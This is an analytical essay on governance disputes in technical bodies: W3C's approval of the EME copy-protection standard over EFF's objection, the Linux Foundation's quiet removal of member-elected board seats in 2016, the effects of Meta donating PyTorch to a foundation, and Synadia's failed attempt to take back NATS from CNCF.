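On 6 July 2017 Berners-Lee, as W3C's Director, approved the standard. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) sorts objections into seven groups, from user protection to film archiving, and answers each. Berners-Lee had supported the idea of the covenant, but members had not reached consensus on it. He thought a minority's request should not block work that members had chartered without that condition. W3C instead recommended that companies not use the DMCA against security and privacy researchers. Halpin reported that W3C's voluntary guidelines on the subject had attracted no support.

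EFF filed the first appeal ever made against a Director's decision, with the required backing of 5% of the members. EFF had wanted W3C to ask whether members should negotiate a covenant before publication, but the ballot only let them approve the decision, reject it or abstain (Mercier, 2017). In mid-September, 108 members voted to approve, 57 voted to reject and 20 abstained.

InfoQ (2017) reported that 58.4% of members had voted to proceed, but that is the share of the 185 members who took part. W3C had 475 members that July, by Halpin's count, so fewer than a quarter of them voted for EME and about 12% voted against it. Most did not vote, which suggests that the dispute mattered intensely to a small part of the consortium and hardly at all to the rest.

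W3C published its copy-protection standard for browsers on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day. W3C kept individual votes secret. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* quotes Cory Doctorow as saying that W3C had previously censured EFF for disclosing even rough proportions from a ballot.

### W3C's case

Berners-Lee set out his reasons for supporting EME in *On EME in HTML5* (2017), before the final review. He personally disliked DRM, writing that it prevents fair use and backup copies, might leave future generations with no usable record of today's films, and puts innocent researchers at risk of severe punishment under section 1201. But he argued that people would watch protected films whatever W3C did, so the question was where they would be safest.

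He compared the alternatives by how much a film's publisher learns about the viewer. With a DVD, it learns nothing. With EME, it learns that the viewer unlocked the film. The browser can stop the decryption module from sending anything more, but the page itself can still monitor the viewer. A phone app can record which scenes someone replays and, if the user grants access, read their calendar. On an open system such as Android or a desktop computer, an app may be able to do worse. His example was Sony's music CDs, which installed spyware on customers' computers.

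He also argued that W3C had no power to forbid anything. If it refused, browser makers would write the same interface elsewhere, and if browsers became unwelcoming to studios, the studios would move viewers to apps or their own set-top boxes. The web would then lose films that people could link to and discuss. Jeff Jaffe, W3C's chief executive, added in *Reflections on the EME debate* that critics had improved the specification's security, privacy and accessibility even though they didn't get their covenant.

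The case for the W3C's involvement is serious, and the comparison with plugins is its strongest part. Chrome and Firefox run the decryption module in a sandbox, which limits what faulty or malicious code can reach, whereas plugins usually had much freer access to the computer. By 2016 the W3C draft also required sites to use encrypted connections and gave users control over identifiers that could track them. Mark Watson of Netflix thought these changes probably wouldn't have happened without the W3C.

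But the gains came from discussing EME at W3C, and the companies had adopted most of them before W3C approved anything. They therefore support W3C's decision to work on EME more than its decision to publish it without a covenant. W3C might reply that companies wouldn't have sent engineers for years to a group that could never finish. W3C's reliance on the sandbox is also awkward, because it left researchers exposed to lawsuits for testing it. Berners-Lee acknowledged that the specification didn't define the sandbox, and W3C later collected its requirements for modules in one place but admitted that it couldn't technically enforce them.

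### Whether the companies could have gone elsewhere

Browser makers had left W3C before. In 2000 W3C stopped developing HTML and turned to XHTML, a stricter successor. At a W3C workshop in June 2004, Mozilla and Opera instead proposed extending HTML and lost an informal vote 14 to 8. Within days they and Apple launched the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG), an informal body that wrote the version of HTML browser makers intended to build.

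XHTML 2, W3C's preferred successor to HTML, never gained browser support. W3C adopted WHATWG's text as the starting point for its own HTML5 in 2007 and gave up on XHTML 2 in 2009. The two bodies then published diverging versions of HTML for years. In May 2019 they agreed that WHATWG would maintain a single version and W3C would stop publishing its own, though W3C could still endorse WHATWG's drafts as W3C standards. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla make up WHATWG's steering group, so four browser makers now control the text of the HTML standard.

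This makes Berners-Lee's warning credible, but EME differed from HTML in that patents on DRM had helped to frustrate earlier attempts at a standard. EFF argued that only W3C could set an interoperable standard, because important patent owners were members and W3C's policy would stop them from enforcing patents against people who used the standard. WHATWG was not an obvious alternative. It had no comparable patent commitments of its own until December 2017, and Ian Hickson, the Google engineer who edited its HTML standard, had called the EME proposal unethical in 2012.

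Halpin's account weakens EFF's argument somewhat. W3C standardised only the interface, not the modules, so its patent policy removed only part of the patent risk. Netflix began using EME in 2013, and the major browsers supported it by 2015, without W3C's final approval. The companies had evidently decided to accept whatever patent risk remained.

W3C's leverage was therefore probably greatest in 2012 and 2013, when the companies still wanted a shared design. Most of that leverage was gone by the time EFF offered its covenant, and Berners-Lee listed the lack of it among the reasons the covenant failed. A refusal in 2017 would have denied the companies an endorsement and a formal patent commitment, but most viewers would have noticed nothing. Setting a condition earlier might have achieved more, or it might have sent the work elsewhere, as in 2004.

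### Capture, drift or a broken rule

The evidence for capture is strongest inside the working group. Halpin counted 273 participants, including 70 invited experts. Of the rest, browser and DRM makers supplied 53%, civil society 4% and accessibility specialists 4%. He called the figures preliminary. The group's chair, Paul Cotton of Microsoft, held that the covenant was outside the group's charter. He was right, but a group with that membership was unlikely to ask for a different charter.

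The consortium as a whole is harder to describe as captured. EFF paid a nonprofit's fee and had one vote, the same as Google. Nothing on the public record resembles the steel producers' recruitment of voters in 1980, and the final decision belonged to Berners-Lee, whom no company had appointed. Even if every browser maker, DRM vendor and film company voted for EME, they would account for only some of the 108 votes in favor. W3C did depend on members' dues, which may have made its leaders reluctant to defy large companies, but they gave other reasons for their decision, and nobody has shown that those were a pretext.

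W3C also did not break its consensus rule, although many critics thought it had. The Free Software Foundation's Day Against DRM campaign complained in *W3C sells out the Web with EME* that W3C defined consensus loosely enough to push EME through despite serious dissent. That is a fair criticism of the definition. The rules let the Director overrule objections if he answered them, and let members reverse him by a majority vote. W3C followed both procedures. But it went against the spirit of the rule by publishing a standard that nearly a third of those voting had opposed, on a question that compromise might have narrowed.

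W3C's adoption of EME is best described as drift from its founding commitments to vendor neutrality and compatible products. Its patent policy had put those commitments into practice by letting anyone implement a standard without asking permission. EME is royalty-free, so it complied with the letter of the policy. But to play a commercial film, a browser also needs a module, and the module's owner can refuse to provide it. In 2019 Samuel Maddock, who was building an open-source browser for watching videos with friends, reported that Google had turned down his request to use its module after about four months. The plugins EME replaced had been no more open, so users hadn't lost an existing freedom. However, W3C had endorsed a standard whose main use depended on a few companies' consent.

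Later events also gave some support to EFF's fears about section 1201. In November 2020 Google had GitHub, the code-sharing site, take down copies of a tool that showed how to defeat the weakest version of Google's module. The tool's author called it a proof of concept, though pirates could have used it too. EFF's covenant would probably have barred Google from suing over the tool. Hall's narrower version might not have, which shows how hard it would have been to decide which tools to protect.

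### W3C without a Director

In 2017 W3C was still an unincorporated project with no bank account. MIT and three partner institutions in France, Japan and China employed its staff, and Halpin noted that W3C had no procedure for replacing Berners-Lee. In January 2023 it became a public-interest nonprofit, incorporated in the United States with charity status. A board now oversees its money and management, and members elect most of its directors.

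New process rules in June 2023 brought the change most relevant to a dispute like the one over EME. When staff can't resolve a formal objection, a council of the chief executive, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group now decides it. Members elect the Advisory Board and most of the architecture group. The council has to explain its decision in a report, which can include dissenting opinions, and members can still appeal. One person can no longer overrule every objection to a standard, but a majority of companies can still outvote a public-interest minority, and web users have no vote in W3C elections.

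In December 2024 W3C adopted its *Ethical Web Principles*, which its architecture group had drafted years earlier, as a formal statement endorsed by its members. One principle is that people must be able to change web pages to suit their needs. EME fits this badly, since its purpose is to stop viewers from doing certain things with a film. The principles guide reviewers but give no one a right to sue, and they contain nothing like EFF's covenant.

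The last major objections under the old system came from Google, Apple and Mozilla, which all opposed a W3C standard for decentralised identifiers. These identifiers let people create online identities without a central registry. Mozilla objected partly because some versions relied on blockchains that consume a great deal of electricity. In June 2022 W3C overruled all three in the Director's name and approved the standard, which showed that large companies could lose. The browser makers had less power here than in 2004 because the technology could work without their browsers.

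Google's Topics system was a harder test of the principles. Chrome would infer people's interests from their browsing history and share some of them with advertisers, to replace tracking cookies. In January 2023 the architecture group reviewed the design, concluded that it left too much of the existing surveillance in place, and asked Google not to proceed. Google began turning it on for Chrome users that July anyway. W3C never made Topics a standard, but Google could still ship it in the world's most popular browser. In October 2025 Google announced that it would retire the system, citing low adoption.

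## The Linux Foundation and who elects its board

Google has one vote in W3C's ballots, the same as a small charity, whereas the Linux Foundation sells seats on its board. Until January 2016, individuals who paid the foundation $99 a year could also elect two of its directors. The board removed that right without announcing it, less than four months after Karen Sandler, who campaigned for companies to obey Linux's licence, said she would stand for one of those two seats.

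### A merger of two Linux groups

Linux is an operating system written by thousands of programmers, many of them as part of their jobs. Two industry groups, the Open Source Development Labs and the Free Standards Group, had promoted it for about six years when their boards voted in January 2007 to merge. The merger won approval the following month, according to Stoughton's *Liaison Report* (2007). The Linux Foundation's founding Platinum members, the highest tier, were Fujitsu, Hitachi, HP, IBM, Intel, NEC, Novell and Oracle. Jim Zemlin, who had run the Free Standards Group, became executive director and still holds the post.

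Tech Insider's *New Linux Foundation Launches* (2007) reproduces the launch announcement, which called the foundation "a nonprofit consortium dedicated to fostering the growth of Linux". The foundation would promote, protect and standardise Linux so that it could compete with closed systems, above all Windows. It would not build Linux or compete with companies that sold it. It would pay Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, and other leading developers of the kernel (the core of the system) so that they could work on it full time and remain independent.

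Zemlin promised a "vendor neutral organization" in an interview for *Linux Foundation Formed With Backing From HP, IBM, Intel* (Babcock, 2007). He meant neutral among the companies behind Linux, since he promised in the same sentence to answer competitors' attacks. The announcement contained nothing about who would elect the board.

The Linux Foundation is an Oregon mutual benefit corporation, a form for nonprofits that serve their members, and has the tax status of a trade association. Under the latest published version of its bylaws, amended in March 2024, members have no claim on the foundation's property, and if it closes, the board must give what is left to organisations that further its purposes (Linux Foundation, 2024). This goes further than tax law requires.

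### Growth

The Linux Foundation had about 86 members in April 2007, according to *The Linux Foundation Boosts Its Membership* (2007). Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 2,126, although the report's section on patents gives "more than 1,400 companies". The larger figure may include organisations that joined only one of the projects the foundation hosts. The foundation now serves nearly 1,500 project communities, and the Linux kernel accounts for 2% of them.

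The tax returns collected in ProPublica's *The Linux Foundation* show revenue of $23.1 million in 2013, $39.3 million in 2015 and $220.7 million in 2024, with a fall only in 2020. The annual report forecasts gross revenue of $311.3 million for 2025. The forecast and the tax returns probably count income differently, so the apparent one-year jump is misleading.

The foundation expected to spend $284.8 million in 2025, of which $8.4 million, or 3%, was for the kernel. Most of the rest supports hosted projects, some of which, like PyTorch, have their own governing boards. Supporting the kernel was the foundation's original purpose, and the $8.4 million is more than a third of its total revenue in 2013. The foundation has also kept its promise to support Torvalds, who appears on the payroll in every tax return from 2015 to 2024. His pay and other compensation came to about $1.6 million in 2024,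 more than Zemlin's $1.4 million.

Martineau reports in *An Open-Source Nonprofit's Growth and Executive Pay Raise Eyebrows* that some critics think the foundation is losing touch with the egalitarian roots of open source. Those roots belong to the wider movement, though, and the eight companies that launched the foundation made no egalitarian promises.

### What $99 bought

The table shows how members chose directors at the start of 2016. The Gold and Silver dues come from Softpedia, and the other figures come from Linux Today's *Linux Foundation Sells Out, Brave New Browser & More…*.

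| Class | Yearly dues | Members | Directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $500,000 | 9 | one each, up to 10 |
| Gold | $100,000 | 16 | 3 |
| Silver | $5,000 to $20,000 | about 250 | 1 |
| Individual | $99 | unknown | 2 |

With nine Platinum members, these classes filled 15 seats, and the kernel developers supplied another director, for a total of 16. Ten Platinum members would have given the same total without the kernel developers' director. In either case, the individuals' two seats made up an eighth of the board. The 2014 tax return also lists 16 directors.

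Individuals could therefore never outvote the companies, but they were better represented than the Silver members, who together paid at least $1.25 million a year and had one director. The nine Platinum members paid $4.5 million, about 11% of the foundation's 2015 revenue, and appointed more than half the board. Some Platinum members also paid for events and for projects the foundation hosted, so they contributed more than 11%, but only their dues entitled them to board seats.

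### The change of January 2016

Linux is released under the GNU General Public License (GPL), an open-source licence that requires companies distributing the software to offer the source code on the same terms. Sandler was executive director of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects and enforces the GPL for some developers. In 2015 the Conservancy was funding a German lawsuit against VMware, a software company and Linux Foundation member, for allegedly breaking the licence.

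Sandler announced her candidacy in a conference speech in late September 2015. About two months later, someone who tried to sign up as an individual member was told that registration was closed while staff worked on the programme, according to a reply he posted in the comments below LWN.net's *Garrett* (2016). In January 2016 a member asked The Register (2016) why the foundation had cancelled his recurring payment. The Register asked the foundation and got no answer.

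The Linux Foundation's new bylaws were dated 15 January 2016. According to Information Age's *Linux Foundation causes uproar by quietly removing community representation from its board*, the board deleted the paragraph that gave individual members "the right to appoint two At-Large Directors" and the wording that had let them take part in choosing directors at all. Individual members became "individual supporters", who got an email address and some discounts but no vote.

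Three days later, apparently unaware of this, Sandler asked individual members for their votes in *I'm Running for the Linux Foundation Board of Directors* (2016), a post on GNOME Blogs. She called the foundation the best representative of companies' interests in free software and praised it for letting individuals elect directors, which trade associations rarely do. The election page soon stopped working.

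### Garrett, Zemlin and Sandler on the motive

Matthew Garrett, a longtime Linux developer, compared the old bylaws with the new and found changes in only two sections, both on this subject. He inferred that the board wanted to keep Sandler out because of the VMware case. The timing and the lack of any announcement support his inference. CIO's *Why did Linux Foundation cut independent board seats* reported that the foundation had also recently stopped contributing money to the Conservancy.

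Zemlin answered a few days later in a statement that the Linux Foundation published. He wrote that the board had the same members and the same ratio of corporate to community directors as before. It had voted to keep Larry Augustin and Bdale Garbee as at-large directors, and the kernel developers still had their seat. He gave two reasons for the change. The board had long discussed offering individual supporters better value, and it wanted to recruit community directors as other leading organisations did, though he named none. Much of the rest of his statement condemned the real sexist abuse of Sandler by people arguing online, although Garrett had asked about voting.

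Zemlin described the board's membership accurately that week, but he left out the main point, which was that the board, rather than individuals, would now choose two of the directors. Before the end of the year, Erica Brescia of the software company Bitnami and Nithya Ruff of Western Digital had replaced Augustin and Garbee, according to Linux Magazine's *The Linux Foundation Announces a New Board of Directors*.

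Sandler would not claim that her candidacy was linked to the change. According to CIO, she told Network World, a trade publication, that the foundation had always been clear that its funders controlled the board. She added that individuals could in theory pool $500,000 to buy a Platinum seat, which would take about 5,050 people paying $99 each. She thought losing two seats might matter little except on very contentious questions, though the board would lose insight.

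The bylaws show what the board did and when, but not why. The most useful clue is the closure of sign-ups around November, though it is ambiguous. It shows that the change was under way well before the January vote, as Zemlin implied, but it came after Sandler's speech. Evidence that the plan was older than September 2015 would have refuted Garrett, but Zemlin offered none. Against Garrett's account, VMware was not a Platinum member and so had no automatic seat from which to press for the change. Two directors out of sixteen also couldn't have blocked anything.

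However, directors attend meetings and can raise awkward subjects there. A board could reasonably worry about a colleague whose charity was paying for a lawsuit against a member. The ordinary remedy is to have that director leave the room when the lawsuit comes up, which would not have affected the other individual members. Garrett's explanation is plausible but unproven. Datamation thought his post was rash, but also thought Zemlin's answer did little to disprove the explanation.

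### Whether the foundation broke a promise

The foundation's descriptions of itself have gradually moved away from Linux. In 2007 its stated purpose was the growth of Linux. In December 2014 it was "accelerating the growth of Linux and collaborative development" (Linux Foundation, 2014), and in 2026 it was "enabling mass innovation through open source" (Linux Foundation, 2026).

The purpose clause in the bylaws has changed less. It keeps the original verbs (promote, protect, standardise) but now applies them to Linux "and other open source software and technologies". According to Garrett's comparison, the board did not change the clause in January 2016. The scope has drifted beyond Linux, but this has done Linux no obvious harm because funding for the kernel and Torvalds has continued.

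The promise that individuals would have a say was in the bylaws and the sales pitch, not in any of these texts. Linux Magazine's *YourName@Linux.com* reported an earlier membership drive in which $99 a year bought an email address and a chance of a seat on the board. People who had paid on those terms lost that chance. Whether they also lost a founding commitment depends on the first bylaws. Zemlin described the 2016 changes as the first improvement for individuals in a decade, which suggests that the individual membership scheme was about as old as the foundation. If so, the board dropped a founding rule, though it had the power to amend it. An LWN.net reader sensibly pointed out that advance notice and a stated reason would have removed much of the suspicion.

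Datamation defended the foundation on different grounds, arguing that companies can't pay for Linux development and conferences without also benefiting everyone else, just as the rich can't have street lights to themselves. That holds for most of what the foundation does, but not where companies and other Linux users want different things. Enforcing the GPL, for example, costs member companies money and gives users rights. The two directors elected by individuals mattered most on such questions.

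### How the foundation chooses its board today

Under the 2024 bylaws, each Platinum member still appoints one director, but the limit on these directors has risen from ten to twenty. Gold members elect three directors and Silver members elect one. The board may appoint up to five more, and two-thirds of the directors can remove any of those five without giving a reason. A full board would have 29 directors, and 24 of them would have to work for member companies. Nonprofits and government bodies may join only as associates, who have no vote.

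The bylaws also contain a safeguard that the imaginary Latch Alliance lacked. A company and its subsidiaries can hold no more than two board seats, and only one in any class, so a large firm can't keep adding directors by enrolling more subsidiaries.

FOSS Force (2020) complained that the foundation had "no community representation in its governance whatsoever". That was an exaggeration, because one of the board's five appointed seats belongs to the kernel developers' Technical Advisory Board. *Zemlin on the Linux Foundation's by-law changes* (Garrett, writing as mjg59, 2016) explains that in 2016 people at a conference for kernel developers elected the advisory board, and its chair by custom became a director. The advisory board is still elected, and anyone qualified to vote may also stand (FOSS Force, 2025). But the foundation's board now fills that seat, with the advisory board's advice.

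The 2025 annual report lists 23 board members, 18 of them with a company's name, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Dan Williams is the only one who was also on the Technical Advisory Board that autumn, so he is almost certainly the kernel developers' director. The report lists him under his employer, Intel.

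## PyTorch and NATS: what changes when a company gives its software to a foundation

Many Linux Foundation projects began as one company's software. The code was usually already open source, so a donation mainly changes who owns the project's name and infrastructure and who makes its rules. The programmers generally stay on the donor's payroll. Meta's donation of PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, is the best-measured example. A 2025 dispute over a messaging system called NATS tested whether a company could take back a project it had donated.

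### What the donor hands over

The project's name is the most important thing to transfer. According to the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Communities and Trademarks* (2020), trademark law requires owners to control how others use their marks, so a company that keeps the name has power over every rival that wants to sell a product built on the project.

Google gave up control of the Kubernetes trademark when it donated the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). The CNCF is a directed fund, meaning a budget inside the Linux Foundation with its own members, charter and governing board. Google insisted that the Linux Foundation own the trademark. In March 2017 the companies involved met in Berlin to discuss who could use the name, and a group then spent months defining what a product must do to be called Kubernetes. One of the project's technical groups now controls that definition,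 so Google can't use the name against a rival cloud provider.

The donor also hands over the project's web address and its code repository, the site where programmers store the code and submit and approve changes. The project then comes under the foundation's rules. Under the CNCF charter (CNCF 2015, since amended), the governing board sets trademark policy, and an eleven-member technical committee can admit, archive or remove projects. Paying companies hold most of the seats on the board, which elects six of the committee's members.

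The donor keeps more than the word "donation" suggests. At the Continuous Delivery Foundation, a sister body of CNCF, contributors keep the copyright to their code and license it to everyone, as they did before. The foundation also has no authority over the donor's engineers, who often understand the software better than anyone else. If the donor gives them other work, the foundation has to find replacements.

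### Measuring the PyTorch donation

Meta, then called Facebook, released PyTorch to the public in 2017, and it competed with Google's TensorFlow. In September 2022 Meta moved PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on the first governing board.

PyTorch's licence stayed the same, so researchers could study the change of control separately from any change in access. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, collected PyTorch's public commits (individual changes to the code) from April 2020 to September 2023. They identified 4,138 contributors and tried to identify their employers from email addresses and online profiles, checking the most active by hand. Of these contributors, 1,402 worked for Meta and 569 for other companies. Most of the rest had no known employer.

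Yue and Nagle used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups changed over the same period. If outside companies' programmers became more active after the donation while unaffiliated programmers did not, a general rise in interest in PyTorch is less likely to explain the increase. They treated April to September 2022 as a separate transition period because Meta and the Linux Foundation had told some companies about the plan before announcing it.

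Meta was the main contributor to PyTorch throughout, making over 70% of all commits. The 72 outside firms the study focuses on made 7.19% of the commits in its data. All outside companies together made about 18% of commits over PyTorch's whole history. Even a large increase in outside commits would therefore add fairly little to the total.

Yue and Nagle report that participation by outside companies rose by about 25%, but their own estimates imply an increase of about 35%. An outside contributor's chance of making a commit in any given month rose from 11.2% before the transition to 15.0% after the announcement. Yue and Nagle got 25% by dividing the increase by the later figure instead of the earlier one. The estimate is also uncertain. Compared with the change among unaffiliated programmers, the increase after the announcement is not statistically significant, although the increase during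 the transition is.

Meta's participation, by contrast, rose during the transition and dropped sharply after the announcement, to about its earlier level or slightly below. Several of Meta's senior PyTorch programmers made their last commits just before the announcement. Overall, the project gained little or nothing in activity, despite the publicity. Yue and Nagle concluded that sharing control doesn't create new effort by itself, because a founder that gives up control also loses some of its reason to invest.

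### The chip makers' response

The outside gains came entirely from chip makers, and this result is statistically much stronger. Yue and Nagle report a 47% rise, but their estimates again imply a larger one. A chip maker's programmer had a 9.9% chance of contributing in a given month before the transition and a 20.2% chance after the announcement, so participation roughly doubled. Participation fell slightly among cloud providers and app developers.

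Fear of hold-up could explain the difference. A company that builds an app with PyTorch uses the same commands as everyone else, and Meta had little reason to break those. A chip maker has to write code that makes PyTorch run well on its own chips, and that code is useless for anything else. Before 2022, Meta alone could have decided to drop support for a chip, so chip makers had the most to gain when its control ended. Nvidia, the one chip maker whose contributions did not rise, also fits this account, because its chips were so popular that Meta could hardly have stopped supporting them.

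The AI boom could also explain the rise in chip makers' work on PyTorch. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months after the PyTorch announcement, and chip makers then wanted their chips to run AI models. To test this explanation, Yue and Nagle looked at TensorFlow, which Google still controlled, and found no similar rise in chip makers' work relative to other companies'. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because TensorFlow was already becoming less popular. A chip maker hurrying to join the boom would naturally have picked the toolkit that most researchers used, whoever owned it.

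The timing answers that objection better, because chip makers' activity began rising in spring 2022, well before ChatGPT. But it also raises a problem for the hold-up explanation. Only companies that Meta and the Linux Foundation had approached could have known about the donation then, yet in one of the study's own checks the later rise came from chip makers without a seat on the first board. Some of them may have heard about it early, which Yue and Nagle could not check because they had no list of the companies approached. Others may have had their own reasons for starting.

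The donation also changed daily practice less than the chip makers' response might suggest. As of July 2024, only Meta employees could give final approval to changes in PyTorch's code, because Meta ran its own products directly from the newest version. The chip makers apparently cared more about who could overrule Meta in a serious dispute than about who approved each change. Linux Foundation staff told the researchers that members did bring questions about support for particular chips to the new board.

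Nagle's research lab receives money from the Linux Foundation and from GitHub, which hosts PyTorch's code. The paper discloses this and states that neither organisation influenced the work. Its main finding did not favour the Linux Foundation, since it contradicted the claim that moving to a foundation brings a project more help overall.

### Why companies donate

If donations don't reliably bring more work, companies must either expect something else from them or expect too much. In *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, Osborne (2024) studied 43 AI projects that companies and other organisations had given to the Linux Foundation between 2018 and 2022. He read their proposals and announcements, received questionnaire replies from 16 projects, and interviewed ten programmers and two foundation employees. Osborne disclosed that he was a Linux Foundation research contractor.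 The programmers who answered may also have been happier with their donations than those who didn't.

All 16 hoped to attract new contributors. Fourteen wanted more people to use the software, and ten wanted to influence industry standards. One maintainer, whose project had started at Uber, said companies hesitate to work on software that a possible competitor controls. Another, from ONNX-MLIR, said his team would do the same work as before and expected outsiders to help it reach its own goals.

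Some motives had little to do with strategy. The Uber programmer donated his project, which he called his "baby", so that it would survive his departure. Clients of the consulting firm that made Kedro, a data-science tool, had asked what would happen to the code if the team disappeared. Kedro's programmers also liked being able to use chat services that their employer restricted. Developers had pushed for the donation in six of the 16 projects, and managers had decided on it in seven.

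Several of the people Osborne interviewed thought that Meta had given PyTorch away to beat TensorFlow. One called the donation "a death knell to TensorFlow", since Google had joined the alliance behind PyTorch and would struggle to compete with it. They were guessing, and no PyTorch maintainer answered the questionnaire. But the theory would explain why Meta gave up control even though PyTorch already had a large community of outside contributors.

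Donors often present these moves as a permanent commitment. Datakin, a start-up, announced that joining the foundation meant its project could "never belong to a company". That is true of the project's name, but leadership is harder to transfer. A maintainer of Elyra, another donated project, told Osborne that the original inventors still led every such project he had seen, and that outsiders mostly gave feedback.

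Older foundations show the same concentration. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that a tenth of the companies in OpenStack, a set of cloud-computing programs with its own foundation, made 80% of the commits. IBM also dominated the Eclipse programming tools long after it had set up a foundation for them. Osborne and colleagues measured three AI projects while a single company ran each one, including PyTorch before its donation, and found that the host company wrote about 80% of the commits.

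OpenStack still had an advantage over those three projects, because its top tenth included several companies and none could set the terms alone. Mark Collier, who moved from OpenStack's foundation to PyTorch's, wrote in the OpenInfra Foundation's *Stewardship, Not Ownership* that the PyTorch Foundation works "without privileging any single contributor, vendor, or use case". A foundation can keep that promise in its rules and still depend on the donor company for most of the labour, which leaves the donor with strong bargaining power if it later changes its mind.

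### Synadia tries to take NATS back

NATS passes messages between programs running on different machines. Derek Collison wrote it around 2010. Its users include AT&T, Walmart and Volvo. In 2018 his company, Synadia, donated it to CNCF under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use the code for almost any purpose, including in commercial products.

Synadia never finished the donation. It had applied to register the NATS name and logo as trademarks, and Collison had promised in writing to transfer them. Then Major League Baseball objected, because fans call the Washington Nationals "the Nats". CNCF's *Protecting NATS and the integrity of open source* (2025) describes what followed. CNCF paid for lawyers and rejected proposed settlement terms that would have limited the community's use of the name. It offered to let Synadia either rename the open-source project and keep NATS as its own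 brand, or transfer the trademarks once the dispute was over. Synadia chose to transfer them, but after settling with the baseball league and accepting $10,000 from CNCF towards its legal costs, it kept the trademarks.

On 27 March 2025 Synadia's lawyers demanded that CNCF hand over NATS's web address and code repository within two weeks. Synadia proposed in writing to leave CNCF, take "complete and exclusive governance" of NATS, and put its main component, the server, under the Business Source License. That licence lets anyone read the code, but the owner can restrict commercial use for up to four years before the code becomes fully open.

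CNCF refused to give NATS back. On 23 April the Linux Foundation asked the US Patent and Trademark Office to cancel Synadia's trademark registrations, according to Heise's *Is a split imminent?*, and CNCF then made the dispute public. It argued that Synadia could stop contributing, or build a commercial version under a new name, but couldn't take back the original. As an example, it pointed to Grafana, a software company that forked the CNCF project Cortex in 2022 and named its version Mimir, while Cortex stayed at CNCF.

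Synadia's complaint had some substance. Collison (2025), in *Looking Ahead with Clarity and Purpose for NATS.io*, wrote that Synadia and its predecessor had paid for about 97% of contributions to the server, and that the top outside contributor ranked 22nd. In response to the same general complaint, CNCF said that more than 700 other organisations had contributed. Both figures can be right, because hundreds of organisations could each have made a few small changes. CNCF had also spent over $90,000 on two security audits and provided marketing and legal help, but this was small compared with the cost of employing a team of programmers for seven years. Collison added that some organisations had stopped paying for support because the software was reliable and well documented.

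Collison was less convincing on what Synadia intended. He denied ever considering "blanket relicensing" and promised that some version of the server would stay under the Apache licence. But under the proposal that CNCF quoted, Synadia would adopt the Business Source License for the server on leaving, with no mention of a second version.

### What settled the dispute

On 1 May 2025, CNCF and Synadia announced an agreement under which Synadia would assign both trademark registrations to the Linux Foundation and continue to maintain NATS (CNCF, 2025). CNCF would keep the web address and repositories, and the code would remain under the Apache licence. If Synadia later made a closed version of the server, it would have to give that version a new name.

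The Apache licence already allowed Synadia to copy the NATS code and sell a version on stricter terms, but Synadia wanted to do this under the name that users knew. CNCF's charter requires the trademark of every project it accepts to go to the Linux Foundation, and Synadia had accepted CNCF's policies in its membership contract. Its lawyers argued that this promise was "not an actual assignment of any rights, and is too vague to be enforceable", The Stack reported. No court or trademark office ruled on the argument. In Runtime's *How Synadia's attempt to exit the CNCF by holding a trademark hostage*, Collison said that Synadia had mistakenly thought the transfer wasn't due until NATS reached CNCF's highest level of maturity. He decided to give up the trademarks because the damage to the community was "not worth it for anyone".

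CNCF was in a strong position because it had a clear written rule and already controlled the web address and repository, but it had weakened that position by letting a donor keep the trademarks for years after the baseball dispute ended. Chris Aniszczyk, its chief technology officer, told Runtime that CNCF had more than 200 projects and had assumed that members would follow the rules. The Linux Foundation's *Form of Trademark Assignment* (2022) offers a remedy. A donor that signs it also authorises Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's executive director, to complete any further paperwork on its behalf, so the donor can't hold up the transfer by failing to sign something later.

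The dispute did prompt a wider check. According to CNCF's *Minutes of a meeting of the Governing Board* (2025), by June CNCF was auditing every project to see whether its donor had met the conditions for joining, including transferring trademarks. Staff expected the audit to take at least several months. Until it ended, CNCF could not be sure that it owned the names of all its projects.

CNCF kept its commitment when doing so was risky. If Synadia left, it was unclear who would fix bugs in software that thousands of other projects relied on, and CNCF had to appeal publicly for new maintainers. CNCF also had a strong interest of its own in winning. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, told The Stack that the fight was more about protecting CNCF's integrity than that of open source. He still agreed with CNCF, since a foundation that lets donors withdraw their projects offers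 little protection to everyone else. He also said many companies don't realise that giving up a trademark can't be undone.

### When the company keeps the name

HashiCorp and Redis had kept control of their software, so they could do what Synadia couldn't. HashiCorp makes Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and networks from written instructions. In August 2023, to stop competitors from selling products built on its code, it moved future versions from an open-source licence to the Business Source License, which Synadia would later choose. Outside contributors had signed an agreement that let HashiCorp license their work on other terms, and no foundation owned the Terraform name.

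Users and rival vendors copied the last open version to create a fork, OpenTofu, which the Linux Foundation took on within six weeks. HashiCorp kept the Terraform name, so those who wanted to keep the old terms had to persuade users to switch to a product they had never heard of. In April 2024 HashiCorp's lawyers accused OpenTofu of copying code from the newly restricted version, which OpenTofu denied.

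The creator of Redis, a fast database that many websites use to store temporary data, had promised more. In 2018 Salvatore Sanfilippo published a post titled "Redis will remain BSD licensed". BSD is a very permissive open-source licence. But in March 2024 the company behind Redis, which by then owned the trademark, dropped it. The old licence allowed this, and the post gave users no way to prevent it. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced a fork called Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Several experienced Redis programmers moved to it.

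Valkey started with an advantage few forks have, because large cloud companies already sold Redis as a service and could move their customers to the fork. Their support also makes it harder to describe Valkey as a community defending itself against a greedy owner. Redis had changed its licence because these same companies were earning money from software that it had largely paid to develop. Synadia made much the same complaint about its own users.

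A company that leaves a CNCF project has to give its own version a new name, as Grafana did, whereas with Terraform and Redis, the people who wanted to keep the software open had to rename their version.

Competition from a fork can still put pressure on the owner. On 1 May 2025, the same day that Synadia gave up its trademarks, Redis released a new version that offered an open-source licence as one option. That licence was stricter than the one Redis had abandoned, and the fork, Valkey, continued as a separate project.

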